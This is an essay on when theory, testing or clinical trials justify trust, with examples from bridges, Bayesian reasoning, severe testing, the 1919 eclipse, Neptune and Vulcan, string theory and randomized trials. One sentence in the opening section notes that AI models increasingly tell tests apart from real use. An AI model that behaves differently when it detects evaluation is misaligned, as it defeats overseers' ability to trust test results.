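# Can Theory Alone Justify Trust? Proof, Testing and Clinical Trials as Standards for AI

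## What counts as a theoretical argument, a test and justified trust

A theoretical argument for trusting a system uses proof, mechanism or established theory, rather than observation of that system, to predict how it will behave. Empirical validation means observing the system, or a fair sample of its kind, under conditions in which it could have failed. Engineers, doctors and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) use both, but in very different proportions.

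In Chile, engineers can open an ordinary new road bridge to traffic based on their calculations, without first parking loaded lorries on it. A company that can explain equally clearly how its new drug works must still try the drug on patients before selling it. Some new bridges are load-tested too. *Bridge load testing for assessment* (Bertola, Bhowmick and colleagues, 2025) reports that Chile reserves load tests at the end of construction for complex bridges and those damaged during building, while engineers in Ecuador use load tests mostly to approve new bridges before opening. Such tests mattered more when engineers had poorer models. According to TRB's *Primer on Bridge Load Testing*, several bridges in Serbia, Switzerland and France collapsed during load tests.

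Still, many people cross bridges that nobody has load-tested, while hardly anyone would want drugs approved without testing. This difference might be justified because engineers have better theories than doctors do, or because engineers can add steel until a sizeable error no longer matters, whereas doctors can't gain a similar margin by raising the dose. It might also be unjustified, in which case one of the two professions has the wrong rule.

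### Trust in a system, for a task, at a level of risk

Trust in a system is justified when the available evidence supports relying on it for a stated task at the level of risk involved. So we can't say whether a system is trustworthy without first specifying the task and the stakes. A translation program that gets one sentence in a hundred wrong is good enough for a restaurant menu but not for the dosage instructions on a bottle of pills. A good record on one task also doesn't automatically justify trust on another. NASA's systems engineering handbook warns engineers not to rely on a reused product's "pedigree" when they use it in a different system.

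Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues define trust similarly in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020). On their account, a person trusts an AI model to keep a "contract", meaning some stated behaviour such as not discriminating by race, and it counts as trust only if the person sees a risk that the model won't. They add that trust is warranted only if it is caused by the model's ability to keep the contract. One way to check is to ask whether the user's trust would fall if the model were made worse. If a doctor trusts a diagnostic program because its interface looks good, her trust fails this check, because it wouldn't fall if the program lost its accuracy. Her trust is unwarranted even if the program is excellent.

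Justified trust, as just defined, is a form of reliance. Some philosophers argue that genuine trust depends on things like good will, so people can only rely on a machine, as they rely on a chair. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) reviews this argument. It may well be right about the ordinary word "trust", but people still have to decide when to rely on a machine, whatever that reliance is called.

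Jacovi and colleagues distinguish two sources of warranted trust in a model. Trust is intrinsic when the user understands how the model actually reaches its decisions and that process matches the user's existing idea of good reasoning. Trust is extrinsic when it comes from how the model behaves. They compare this to trust in a doctor. One patient trusts her because she cites respectable studies, and another because she has a long history of correct diagnoses.

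A user who doesn't know what good reasoning looks like in a field gains no intrinsic trust from seeing inside a model, however simple the model is. Extrinsic trust amounts to trust in the test. The user has to assume that the test cases resemble future cases, that the world won't change in ways that end the resemblance, and that the score measures the behaviour that matters. These are auxiliary assumptions, the further premises needed to get from a result or a theory to a prediction about the world, and they often fail. Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, describes a common mistake with early medical models, in which developers trained a model on one hospital's data and wrongly concluded that it would perform well at another. More recently, AI models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, which is a new reason to doubt that test cases resemble future ones.

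Intrinsic trust corresponds closely, but not exactly, to theory, and extrinsic trust to testing. Learning how a system works requires observing its insides, so only the step from those observations to what the system will do is theoretical. Tests also rely on theory. Lantsoght (2019), in *Current Codes and Guidelines*, quotes a British guideline for testing existing bridges under loads too light to bend them permanently. Its drafters thought it impossible to derive a safe capacity directly from such a test with any confidence. Engineers instead use the measurements to correct their calculation, which then gives the capacity.

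### Four kinds of theoretical argument

An AI system's behaviour is unusually hard to infer from its internal workings. A trained AI model is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, which a program tunes until the function does well on example data. The designers choose the data, the tuning procedure and the layout of the function, but they do not write the rules that the finished model follows, so they cannot work out its response to a new input by reading those rules, as a programmer might with ordinary code.

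They can still argue about it from theory. Shen lists several short inferences from a model's design to its behaviour, including examples of four kinds of argument worth distinguishing.

The most rigorous kind of theoretical argument is deductive proof, in which the behaviour follows logically from an exact description of the system. For example, if a model processes each item in a list without using its position and then averages the results, shuffling the list cannot change the output. This holds for every list, including those nobody will ever run the model on, so no amount of testing could establish it.

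An argument from mechanism reasons from causes to the effect they produce. In Shen's example, researchers examine an image classifier and discover that it uses spoons to recognise chocolate sauce. They can then predict that it will probably mislabel a picture of a spoon with no sauce. The prediction could be wrong, because they may have found only one of the causes, and some other feature of the picture may outweigh the spoon.

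A third kind of argument applies an established theory to a new case. Shen mentions a model whose equations include competition among members of one species, so the population changes it learns will be consistent with such competition whatever the data. A user who wants accurate forecasts needs the auxiliary assumption that this competition governs the population being modeled.

Finally, someone may be able to set an upper bound on how badly things could go without predicting what will happen. One training method guarantees a limit on a model's average error. If the procedure gives a value of 1.6, the average error will be at most 1.6 on any dataset within a fixed statistical distance of the training data. Such a bound can be very useful to someone who has no idea which mistakes the model will make, but the guarantee no longer applies once the real data are beyond that distance.

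The kinds overlap (the bound on average error rests on a proof), and a real case for safety will often use several at once.

### Ways for a good argument to miss

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. The shuffling proof is valid, but if a programmer has accidentally left position labels in the data, one of its premises is false of the actual model, and the proof gives no reason to trust that model. Shen quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth's warning about possible bugs in a piece of code: "I have only proved it correct, not tried it".

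A sound argument can also have a conclusion that is of little use. Shen suggests rating evidence about a model from 1 to 5, and gives some mathematical proofs close to 5 for correctness but only 1 or 2 for relevance to what users want. Performance on data not used in training can score 4 on both. The numbers are illustrative, but the pattern is familiar, because the properties that mathematicians can state exactly are often not the ones that users care about.

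Engineers describe this gap with the terms verification and validation. Verification establishes that a product meets its specification, the exact statement of what it must or must not do. Validation establishes that the product serves its purpose in the setting where people will use it, and so that the specification fits the need. In NASA's handbook, the question for verification is "Was the end product realized right?" and the question for validation is "Was the right end product realized?" For example, a lender might verify that a credit-scoring model satisfies a particular formula for fairness. But as Jacovi and colleagues point out, different formulas capture different aspects of fairness, and no model can satisfy them all. The lender would still need validation to establish that it picked the right one.

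NASA's engineers may verify or validate a product by test, analysis, inspection or demonstration, so the distinction between verification and validation does not match the one between theory and testing. "Empirical validation" is narrower than the engineers' "validation" because it covers only observation.

An untested theory differs from a well-tested theory applied to an untested system. The bridge is new, but the mechanics behind the calculation has been tested on many other structures. The rationale for a new drug, by contrast, may include a claim about the disease that no one has yet checked in humans. Shen does not distinguish these cases. Shen writes that trusting a model purely from knowledge of its internals is like trusting a system, a scientific theory or a drug on theoretical arguments instead of empirical demonstration, and that people do not regard such arguments as enough.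 That is true of new scientific theories and most new drugs, but it is much less obviously true of systems in general, and an untested bridge is a possible counterexample.

### Putting numbers on trust

Shen defines a model's trustworthiness as a probability: how likely it is to succeed at the stated task, given the evidence about its behaviour. The phrase "given the evidence" has an exact meaning. The conditional probability of A given B is the share of the probability of B that belongs to cases in which A is true as well:

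P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

Bayes' theorem follows from this definition in a line of algebra:

P(A | B) = P(B | A) × P(A) / P(B)

P(A) is the prior, the probability of A before the evidence B comes in, and P(A | B) is the posterior, the probability afterwards.

Suppose a factory has made 1,000 devices, of which 900 are safe and 100 are not. If 95% of the safe devices and 20% of the unsafe ones pass a test, then 855 safe devices and 20 unsafe ones pass, 875 in all. The probability that a device is safe given that it passed is therefore 855/875, or about 97.7%. Bayes' theorem gives the same result: 0.95 × 0.90 / 0.875. For a device that passes, the chance of being unsafe has fallen from 10% to about 2.3%.

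If the test were easier, so that unsafe devices passed 90% of the time, 90 of them would pass along with the 855 safe ones, and a pass would raise the probability of safety only from 90% to 90.5%. A pass would hardly be evidence of safety, because almost every device would pass, safe or not. A severe test is one that a claim would probably fail if it were false. The original test is fairly severe in this sense, and the easier one is not.

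The prior also matters. If half of the devices are unsafe, 475 safe devices and 100 unsafe ones pass the original test, so a device that passes has only an 82.6% probability of being safe. A theoretical argument usually enters the calculation through the prior. A good one is a reason to start from a 90% probability of safety rather than 50%, and the same test result then supports much more trust.

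Two people can therefore share all the test data and still disagree. Petrolo, Kubyshkina and Primiero, in *Prior to Trust* (2024), imagine a classifier that has done well in tests at recognising wolves and then labels a Siberian husky as a wolf. A novice accepts the label. A dog trainer, who has the same confidence in the test record, rejects it because she can recognise a husky. The trainer doubts only one answer, but the same reasoning applies to whole systems. A prior can reflect real knowledge, like hers, or mere prejudice.

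### Three positions

One answer to the puzzle of the bridge and the drug is that testing is always required, and that we can trust a new bridge without testing it only because earlier structures have in effect served as tests. Shen comes close to this view for AI, arguing that being able to run a model at will is enough to evaluate trust in it, and that for many real problems no other method is enough. Shen makes an exception for models and tasks so simple that knowledge of the internals is enough. In medicine, *The Allure of Simplicity* describes a related view, reliabilism, which holds that accuracy matters more than explanation and that AI models should meet the same standards of evidence as other medical interventions.

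On a second view, theory can suffice under stated conditions, for example when the theory is well tested, the system falls within its range and the margin for error is wide. NASA's handbook offers this view limited support. It accepts mathematical analysis as a method of verification, generally when there is no finished product to test, but it also calls for final end-to-end tests on the actual flight hardware before launch, if possible.

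The remaining position is that trust requires both a theoretical argument and tests. An untested argument may rest on a false premise that nobody has noticed, and successful tests give little reason to expect that the next case will be like the last if no argument supports them. The British bridge engineers work in roughly this way, correcting a calculation by measurement and then relying on it. Strict believers in testing think a long enough record of success can justify trust in a system even if nobody can explain that record. People who hold the combined view disagree, at least for conditions that the record does not cover.

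## How science tests theories, and whether a theory can be confirmed untested

Engineers can trust an untested bridge because the mechanics behind it is well tested. We then have to ask how hard a theory's tests must have been before people rely on it, and whether a theory could deserve trust without passing any.

### Risky predictions and severe tests

The philosopher Karl Popper held that scientists should test a theory by trying to refute it. He thought a scientific theory has to rule some observations out, and that the best tests are of risky predictions, which would probably fail if the theory were wrong. He admired Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity because it implied that gravity bends starlight passing the Sun by a definite amount, which astronomers could measure. Popper called a theory that survives such tests "corroborated", but he did not think surviving them showed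 the theory to be true, or even probable.

In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing*, Mayo (2018) thinks that Popper had the right idea but never worked it out. On her account, data are good evidence for a claim only if they fit the claim and would probably have fitted it worse had the claim been false. Anyone can meet the first condition by waiting for the results and then inventing a claim to match, so the second is the demanding one. Mayo (2025) restates the requirement in *Error Statistics versus Bayes Factor Tests*, asking for a test that would probably have found the claim false "just if it is". This also rules out a test that finds fault with every claim, true or false.

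Mayo illustrates severity with a repaired cooling system that should keep a plant's waste water at an average of 150 degrees Fahrenheit or less. Engineers take 100 readings. Single readings have a standard deviation (a measure of scatter) of 10 degrees, so the average of 100 readings has a standard deviation of 10/√100, or 1 degree. Suppose the average is 152. If the true mean were 150, the engineers would have got a lower average about 97% of the time, so the claim that the true mean is above 150 passes with a severity of 0.97. The claim that it is above 153 has a severity of only 0.16, because if the true mean were 153, the engineers would get an average of 152 or less just 16% of the time.

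If the average had been 151, the engineers would have had no strong evidence that the water was too hot, but they couldn't have concluded that it was cool enough either, because water slightly above the limit would often produce such a reading. On this result, the claim that the mean is at most 150 has a severity of 0.16, and the claim that it is at most 153 has a severity of 0.97. So a reassuring test result supports only the safety claims that the test would probably have refuted if they were false.

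### Starlight in 1919

General relativity predicts that light grazing the Sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). If light has weight but space is not curved, it bends half as much, about 0.87 arcseconds, which astronomers of the time called the Newtonian value. A third possibility was that light does not bend at all. Einstein's theory had no adjustable numbers he could have used to change his prediction afterwards.

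Stars close to the Sun are visible only during a total eclipse. On 29 May 1919, British astronomers photographed the stars around the eclipsed Sun from Sobral in Brazil and from Principe, an island off West Africa. They compared these photographs with others of the same stars at night. Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody (2020), in *The 1919 eclipse results that verified General Relativity and their later detractors*, reanalysed the published measurements:

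| Telescope | Usable plates | Deflection (arcseconds) | Distance from 1.75 | Distance from 0.87 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sobral, 4-inch | 7 | 1.98 ± 0.18 | 1.3 standard deviations | 6.2 standard deviations |
| Principe | 2 | 1.61 ± 0.45 | 0.3 standard deviations | 1.6 standard deviations |

The claim that the deflection is larger than 0.87 arcseconds passed a very severe test, because if it were false, the 4-inch telescope at Sobral would almost certainly have given a figure below the 1.98 it gave. The Principe plates alone give a lower severity, about 0.95, because cloud spoiled most of them. Both results are compatible with Einstein's figure.

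These calculations assume that the telescopes did not produce the shift themselves. Arthur Eddington, who led the Principe expedition, reported that the astronomers checked this by photographing a different group of stars, at the same height in the sky but with no Sun in front of them. A fault in the instrument should have displaced those stars too, but the astronomers found no appreciable displacement.

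The astronomers threw out the results from a second telescope at Sobral. Its images were blurred during the eclipse, and the deflection came to either 0.93 or 1.52 arcseconds, depending on what they assumed had caused the blurring. In 1980 the philosophers John Earman and Clark Glymour accused Eddington of bias, partly because they thought these plates were about as good as the ones from Principe. According to Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody, Earman and Glymour mistakenly compared the scatter among the blurred Sobral plates (0.48) with the total uncertainty at Principe (0.45), which also includes systematic error. The scatter at Principe was only 0.22. Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody also found that every standard way of combining all three sets of data gives a deflection slightly above Einstein's prediction.

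Discarding data can ruin a test's severity, because an astronomer who drops whatever disagrees with the theory will find agreement whether or not the theory is true. But the team at Sobral noticed the distortion early enough to stay in Brazil until July and take night photographs with the same distortion. This gave them a reason to distrust the telescope that did not depend on the result it gave. The Greenwich team under the Astronomer Royal, Frank Dyson, excluded the plates, while Eddington worked separately on his own plates.

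Even a severe test supports only part of what people want to conclude from it. Mayo separates three claims: that starlight near the Sun shifts by about the predicted amount, that the Sun's gravity causes the shift, and that general relativity is right about gravity as a whole. Physicists used the photographs to test the size of the shift. To attribute it to gravity, they had to rule out other causes, and each one was either far too weak or inconsistent with something they already knew. For example, if the Sun's outer atmosphere refracted light strongly enough to explain the shift, comets would explode when they passed near the Sun.

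Earman objected to Mayo's account on the grounds that physicists in 1919 couldn't rule out some unexplored theory of gravity that predicted the same bending of starlight. Mayo accepts the point and thinks that, on the evidence of 1919, general relativity as a whole had not passed a severe test. Physicists measured the bending precisely only decades later, using radio waves from quasars.

Mayo also argues that finding no deflection in 1919 would not have refuted Einstein, because such crude instruments could easily have missed a real one. That is true of the blurred telescope but seems too pessimistic about the 4-inch one, whose error was only about a tenth of the predicted deflection.

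### Neptune and Vulcan

A theory implies what an astronomer will see only when combined with auxiliary assumptions. If theory T and assumptions A together imply observation O, and O does not occur, then T and A cannot both be true, but logic does not determine which to give up. This is the Duhem-Quine problem, named after the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* calls it "holist underdetermination".

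*Dark Energy, Paradigm Shifts, and the Role of Evidence* (Lahav and Massimi, 2014) describes the discovery of Neptune, a classic case of how scientists respond when a prediction fails. By the early nineteenth century, astronomers knew that Uranus was straying from its calculated orbit. The calculation used Newton's law of gravity and a list of the known planets, so either could be wrong. Friedrich Wilhelm Bessel considered changing the law, but experiments ruled out his version. Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams instead proposed that an unseen planet was pulling Uranus off course, and each independently calculated where it would have to be. In September 1846, Johann Galle in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of the position Le Verrier had predicted.

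Le Verrier then turned to Mercury, whose point of closest approach to the Sun moves round slightly faster than Newton's law implies, by about 43 arcseconds a century. He again inferred an unseen body, this time between Mercury and the Sun. After an amateur astronomer reported seeing an object cross the Sun in 1859, Le Verrier announced that he had discovered a planet, which he called Vulcan. Astronomers looked for it for decades, and several claimed to have found it, but it does not exist. The error was in Newton's law, and in 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for the extra 43 arcseconds.

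The same astronomer predicted both Neptune and Vulcan by applying the same well-tested theory to the same kind of discrepancy. Before anyone looked, no one could have told from the reasoning alone which prediction was true. If anything, the argument for Vulcan was stronger, because the method had already worked for Neptune.

Past observations might have given some warning. *Vulcan and anomalous displacement of Mercury's perihelion* (2022) includes a calculation that a single planet could explain the discrepancy only if it had 1.6 times Mercury's mass, and people might then have seen it since antiquity. But this warning comes from observing the sky, not from Newton's theory, and it doesn't apply to a swarm of small bodies, which Le Verrier also considered.

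Philosophers disagree about what scientists should do in such a position. Popper saw the proposal of a new planet as an attempt to protect Newton's theory from refutation, though the proposal could itself be tested. Imre Lakatos replied that scientists hardly ever drop a successful theory over one failed prediction. They protect its "hard core", such as the law of gravity, by adjusting a "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions. He thought they were right to do so as long as the adjustments led to new predictions that came true. Neptune was a good adjustment by that standard and Vulcan a bad one, but nobody could have applied the standard until astronomers had searched for both planets. Duhem thought scientists had to fall back on "good sense".

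A recent Bayesian treatment makes the comparison more exact. Costa (2025), in *Evidence and Elimination*, treats a theory and its auxiliary assumptions as a single model M, and compares models by how probable each makes the data D. If a model has an adjustable quantity θ, one averages over the values that θ might take:

p(D | M) = ∫ p(D | θ, M) p(θ | M) dθ

The average is lower for models that fit only after adjustment. In 1915, for example, astronomers put Mercury's unexplained motion at 45 ± 5 arcseconds a century, and general relativity implied 43. Suppose a rival model allowed any value from 0 to 200, all equally likely. Someone could make it match the data perfectly by picking the right value. But if the ±5 is a standard deviation, general relativity makes the data about 15 times as probable as the rival does (0.074 against 0.005 per arcsecond), because the rival spreads its probability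 over such a wide range.

According to Costa, scientists eliminate a theory only when a rival makes the data much more probable. This describes well how Newton's law lost to Einstein's, but it does not help with the decision Le Verrier faced in 1859. The probability of the Vulcan model fell sharply because astronomers searched for the planet and Einstein produced an alternative, and Le Verrier had neither the search results nor the alternative.

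### Dawid's case for confirmation without direct tests

Some theories cannot be tested by experiment for the foreseeable future. The best-known example is string theory, which treats particles as tiny strings and aims to unite gravity with the other forces. Its distinctive effects are probably many orders of magnitude beyond what any present experiment could detect, but many of the physicists who work on it trust it anyway.

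Dawid (2017), in *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics*, defends trust of this kind. He uses "confirm" in the Bayesian sense, in which evidence E confirms a hypothesis H if P(H | E) is even slightly greater than P(H). Here H is the hypothesis that a theory is viable, meaning that its predictions agree with all the data anyone could collect within some range, such as up to a given energy. Dawid calls confirmation non-empirical when the theory itself could not predict that kind of evidence. Such evidence is still an observation about the world, usually about how research has gone.

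He offers three arguments:

- **No alternatives.** Scientists have searched long and hard for another theory that solves the same problem, and have found none.
- **Track record.** Earlier theories in the field that met the same conditions have tended to succeed once someone tested them.
- **Unexpected explanation.** Physicists developed the theory for one problem, and it turned out to solve others as well.

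All three observations bear on how many theories could account for the existing data. If there are very few, scientists will struggle to find an alternative, they will often pick a theory that later succeeds, and each theory will tend to solve several problems, because there are more problems than theories. So each observation is evidence that possible theories are scarce, which makes it more likely that the theory scientists have found is viable.

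The strongest point in favour of this defence is that anyone who trusts a well-tested theory already relies on a similar assumption. Past data are always compatible with more than one theory. If countless serious rivals fitted every past observation but disagreed about future ones, nobody would have a reason to expect the familiar theory to predict correctly. An engineer who relies on mechanics to design a new bridge assumes that no serious rival theory both fits the record of past structures and predicts that this bridge will fall. Dawid asks physicists to make the same kind of assumption about string theory, with much less support for it.

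He does not extend the defence to elegance. Nobody has a clear measure of it, and an argument from elegance involves no observation that connects it with success. He also concedes that each of his three arguments is weak alone. Scientists may have found no alternatives because they weren't clever enough. A track record is little evidence about a new theory unless there is some reason to class it with the old ones. A theory may unexpectedly explain further problems because the problems are linked in a way that has nothing to do with that particular theory. *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment* (2023), which applies the scheme to the idea that the early universe expanded extremely fast, quotes the resulting rule that significant confirmation requires at least two of the three arguments.

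### The no-alternatives theorem

The no-alternatives argument has a mathematical version. *The No Alternatives Argument* (Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger, 2014) proves that, under certain assumptions, scientists' failure to find an alternative to a theory raises the probability that the theory is empirically adequate, meaning consistent with all past and future observations.

Let T be the statement that the theory is adequate, and F the statement that scientists have found no alternative. Y is the number of alternatives that exist, found or not. To count, an alternative must meet the same theoretical constraints, fit the existing data and make different predictions about future experiments. D stands for the difficulty of the problem and everything else that affects the search, such as how clever the scientists are. The proof uses five assumptions:

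1. For anyone who already knew Y, learning F would make no difference to the probability of T.
2. D is independent of Y.
3. A larger Y never makes a fruitless search more likely, and greater difficulty never makes one less likely.
4. A larger Y never makes T more likely.
5. For at least one pair of values of Y, both with some probability, the smaller value makes T strictly more likely and also, at some level of difficulty, makes F strictly more likely.

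Confirmation means that P(T | F) is greater than P(T), which is the same as saying that P(T and F) is greater than P(T) × P(F). Write y(i) for the probability that there are exactly i alternatives, d(j) for the probability of difficulty j, t(i) for the probability of T given i alternatives, and f(i, j) for the probability of F given i alternatives and difficulty j. The first two assumptions allow one to write each side as a sum:

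P(T and F) = Σ d(j) y(i) t(i) f(i, j)

P(T) × P(F) = [Σ y(k) t(k)] × [Σ d(j) y(i) f(i, j)]

Subtracting the lower line from the upper and grouping the terms in pairs gives:

P(T and F) − P(T) × P(F) = ½ Σ d(j) y(i) y(k) [t(i) − t(k)] [f(i, j) − f(k, j)]

The sum runs over every difficulty j and every pair of values i and k. By assumptions 3 and 4, neither bracket can be negative if i is smaller than k, and neither can be positive if i is larger. So the product of the two brackets is never negative, and assumption 5 makes it positive at least once. The sum is therefore positive, which completes the proof.

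Dawid and colleagues extend the result to people who think there may be infinitely many alternatives but aren't certain of it. Herzberg (2014), in *A note on "The no alternatives argument"*, proved a more general version that doesn't need the second assumption.

### How much the theorem establishes

The theorem guarantees only that the probability rises, and the size of the rise depends on the probabilities assumed. In an invented example, a physicist thinks there is a 20% chance that her theory has no alternatives and an 80% chance that it has many. She gives the theory a 90% chance of being adequate if there are none and a 10% chance if there are many, which comes to 26% overall. If there are no alternatives, her search for alternatives is bound to fail. If there are many, it fails 10% of the time when the problem is easy and 90% of the time when it is hard.

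| Her initial probability that the problem is hard | P(T) before the search | P(T) after it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 26% | 67% |
| 50% | 26% | 37% |
| 100% | 26% | 27% |

When she is unsure about the difficulty, the failed search mostly raises her probability that the problem is hard, from 50% to 77%. Dawid and colleagues point out this weakness themselves. It fits well with Mayo's idea of severity, by which a fruitless search severely tests the claim that there are no alternatives only if the searchers would probably have found one had it existed. That condition holds only in the top row.

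The first assumption is also more doubtful than it looks. It fails if whatever makes alternatives hard to find also makes it hard to get the original theory right. Scientists who understand a problem poorly may both overlook the alternatives and choose the wrong theory. Their failure to find alternatives would then be evidence of that poor understanding, and could even lower the probability that their theory is adequate.

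The philosopher Kyle Stanford has argued that scientists repeatedly failed to think of theories that their successors came to accept. General relativity was one of these unconceived alternatives throughout the nineteenth century. No one can count the theories that no one has thought of, so the initial probabilities for Y, the number of alternatives, can't be based on a count. Dawid and colleagues leave it to scientists in each field to decide what counts as a distinct theory, and they argue that only a dogmatic sceptic would be certain that the number of alternatives is infinite.

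Van Basshuysen, in *Dawid et al.'s (2015) No Alternatives Argument*, objects that the proof begs the question against empiricists, since it can't convince anyone who does not already accept non-empirical confirmation. This seems right about strict empiricists. The fifth assumption applies only to a person who already assigns some probability to there being few alternatives, and who already thinks that having few would make the theory more credible. The proof shows how that person should respond to a failed search for alternatives, but it gives nobody else a reason to start from those beliefs.

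The argument also applies less often than one might expect. *No alternative to proliferation* (2017) points out that cautious scientists rarely claim a theory has no alternatives, and more often call it the best available or the only option left.

Dawid and colleagues suggest basing the starting probabilities on the track record of similar theories. If those theories have usually succeeded, they probably had few alternatives, and the new theory may have few as well. In the invented example, suppose a good record raises the probability of no alternatives from 20% to 60%. The theory's chance of being adequate then starts at 58%, and a failed search for alternatives, with a 50% chance that the problem is hard, raises it to 70%, so most of the trust comes from the record. In *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, Dawid argues that the probabilities needed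 for a large rise are plausible for a successful research field, but a field counts as successful because its theories have passed tests.

So the track record is empirical, and Dawid agrees. He writes that significant non-empirical confirmation arises only if there is empirical confirmation somewhere else in the field. His proposal is therefore less radical than its name suggests. It extends trust from theories that scientists have tested to similar ones they haven't, and whether that trust is justified depends on what counts as similar.

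The case of Vulcan shows that Dawid's three arguments can badly mislead. In 1859 Newton's law had an outstanding record, a long list of unexpected successes and no serious competitor, so all three arguments would have favoured relying on it for Mercury. Mercury's closeness to the Sun arguably put it outside the range in which the law had been tested, but nobody knew then that closeness to the Sun would matter.

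Critics also question which theories, including general relativity, physicists really endorsed before testing them. *String theory, Einstein, and the identity of physics* (2021) includes the objection that Einstein was checking his ideas against Mercury's orbit as he developed them, while alternatives circulated. On that reading, general relativity is a poor precedent for string theory.

### Ellis and Silk's objection

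The dispute became public when Ellis and Silk (2014), in *Defend the integrity of physics*, attacked the idea that a sufficiently elegant and explanatory theory needs no experimental test. They accused Dawid of changing the standard of evidence so that theoretical discoveries could take the place of observations. They wrote that we cannot know that there are no alternative theories, and that the search for a unified theory may even rest on a false premise, since gravity might not be the kind of force that unites with the others. They listed attractive theories that turned out to be wrong, including the steady-state universe and Lord Kelvin's theory that atoms are vortices. To test whether a theory is scientific, they proposed asking what possible evidence would persuade its supporters to abandon it. They also worried about the public, because if physicists could exempt their favourite theories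 from testing, pseudoscientists could ask for the same treatment.

Dawid replied that the critics had misread "confirmation". In ordinary use, a confirmed theory is one that scientists have established beyond reasonable doubt, but he means only that it has become more probable. He writes that non-empirical confirmation has never been conclusive in any field, and he expects strong empirical testing to remain the only way to settle a question in fundamental physics. His definition of viability also excludes theories that make no predictions.

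This answers the charge that he wants to abolish testing, but not the point about unknown alternatives, which Earman raised about the eclipse and Stanford raises in general. Dawid needs only a probability that the alternatives are few, but as the example above shows, that probability can be almost worthless if the problem is hard enough. Mayo distinguishes a probable claim from a well-tested one. Even if Dawid is right that string theory's chances have risen, the theory remains untested, and people who want to rely on a theory often need to know how well it has survived attempts to show that it is wrong.

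Dawid makes a related distinction between knowledge and use. He argues that in fundamental physics it is worth knowing that a theory is probably viable, even if no proof is in sight. But when medical researchers look for a cure, "all that counts" is ending up with one that is "sufficiently well tested to use".

### The Higgs boson and the missing superpartners

Particle physics has had both a success and a disappointment in trusting theories before they were tested. The success was the Higgs boson, a particle associated with the mechanism that gives other elementary particles their mass. Physicists predicted it in 1964 and found it in 2012 at the Large Hadron Collider, near Geneva. Dawid describes trust in the mechanism before the discovery as very strong and nearly unanimous.

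Many physicists also expected the collider to find superpartners. According to supersymmetry, an idea central to string theory, every known kind of particle has an undiscovered partner. Ellis and Silk noted that the collider had detected none by the end of 2014, and it has found none since.

The two expectations had different support. The Higgs mechanism was part of the standard model of particle physics, which had already passed many tests, and physicists could see no other way to account for the existing data. Their confidence was also limited to the general principle. Dawid and colleagues explain that physicists did not claim to know whether there was one Higgs particle or several, or whether it had parts.

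Physicists expected superpartners within the collider's range, though no data required them to be there, largely because they would explain why the Higgs boson is so light without a very precise cancellation between unrelated numbers. The preference for theories that avoid such cancellations is called naturalness. *What Naturalness Measures* (2026) examines an attempt to defend this preference with Dawid's track-record argument, and concludes that the track record is real but does not support the defence.

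Dawid's criteria do fairly well in these two cases. Physicists had proposed other explanations for the light Higgs, so the no-alternatives argument was weaker for superpartners from the start. But two cases with known outcomes are a weak test of the criteria. Experiments refuted the SU(5) theory, an elegant attempt to unite three of the fundamental forces, and a fair track record for particle physics would have to include such failures.

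The Higgs prediction was also riskier, in Popper's sense, than the prediction of superpartners, because a failed search would have been harder to explain away. Supporters of supersymmetry can always suppose that the superpartners are too heavy for the collider to produce, so the failed search is strong evidence against superpartners within the collider's range but much weaker evidence against supersymmetry in general. If the collider had found neither the Higgs boson nor anything else that could fill its role, physicists would have had to give up the Higgs mechanism.

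## Why medicine requires clinical trials

Doctors who trust a mistaken theory can kill patients, whereas physicists who trusted the Higgs mechanism before 2012 risked little besides their time. *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning* (Howick, 2011) gives examples of treatments that were probably useless or harmful, including bloodletting, putting babies to sleep on their stomachs and certain drugs for irregular heartbeats. Doctors adopted them because they thought they understood how each one worked. Medicine's main protection against such mistakes is the randomized trial, which assigns people to a treatment or comparison group by chance.

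### What a randomized trial does

Before enrolling anyone, researchers write down a hypothesis, for example that a drug lowers the death rate over the following year, and calculate how many patients they need to test it. They then randomly assign each patient to a group that gets the drug or a control group that gets a placebo (a dummy pill). Neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting which. At the end, the researchers compare the two groups on the outcome they chose at the start.

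Clinical trials need a control group because patients change without treatment. Pratt, Hallstrom and colleagues (1991), in *Avoiding interpretive pitfalls when assessing arrhythmia suppression after myocardial infarction*, followed 100 heart attack survivors with irregular heartbeats who took a placebo for a year. At the first follow-up recording, irregular beats had apparently fallen by at least 70% in 27% of the patients, and after six recordings 48% had shown such a fall at least once. Without a control group, a doctor would have credited the pill with this improvement, and might also have blamed it for the deaths, heart failure and other serious events that 19% of the patients suffered during the year.

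A control group helps only if it resembles the treated group. Suppose 1,000 people have the same disease. Half are otherwise healthy, and 10% of them will die within a year. The other half are frail, and 30% of them will die. A new drug has no effect at all, but it appeals more to the healthier patients:

| Group | Healthier | Frail | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the drug | 400 | 100 | 40 + 30 = 70 | 14% |
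| Chose not to take it | 100 | 400 | 10 + 120 = 130 | 26% |
| Got the drug by chance | 250 | 250 | 25 + 75 = 100 | 20% |
| Got the placebo by chance | 250 | 250 | 25 + 75 = 100 | 20% |

When patients choose whether to take the useless drug, it seems to cut deaths almost in half. This is an example of confounding, where another factor, here general health, affects both who takes the treatment and how well they do. Random assignment removes the link between health and treatment, so the apparent benefit disappears.

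Researchers could also remove it by comparing healthy patients only with healthy ones and frail patients only with frail ones, but that works only for differences they have thought of and measured. Random assignment tends to balance every difference, including ones nobody knows about. The balance isn't perfect, but in a trial of this size, the drug group would usually contain between 234 and 266 of the healthier patients. At either end of that range, the expected death rates would differ by only about 1.3 percentage points, compared with 12 when the patients chose.

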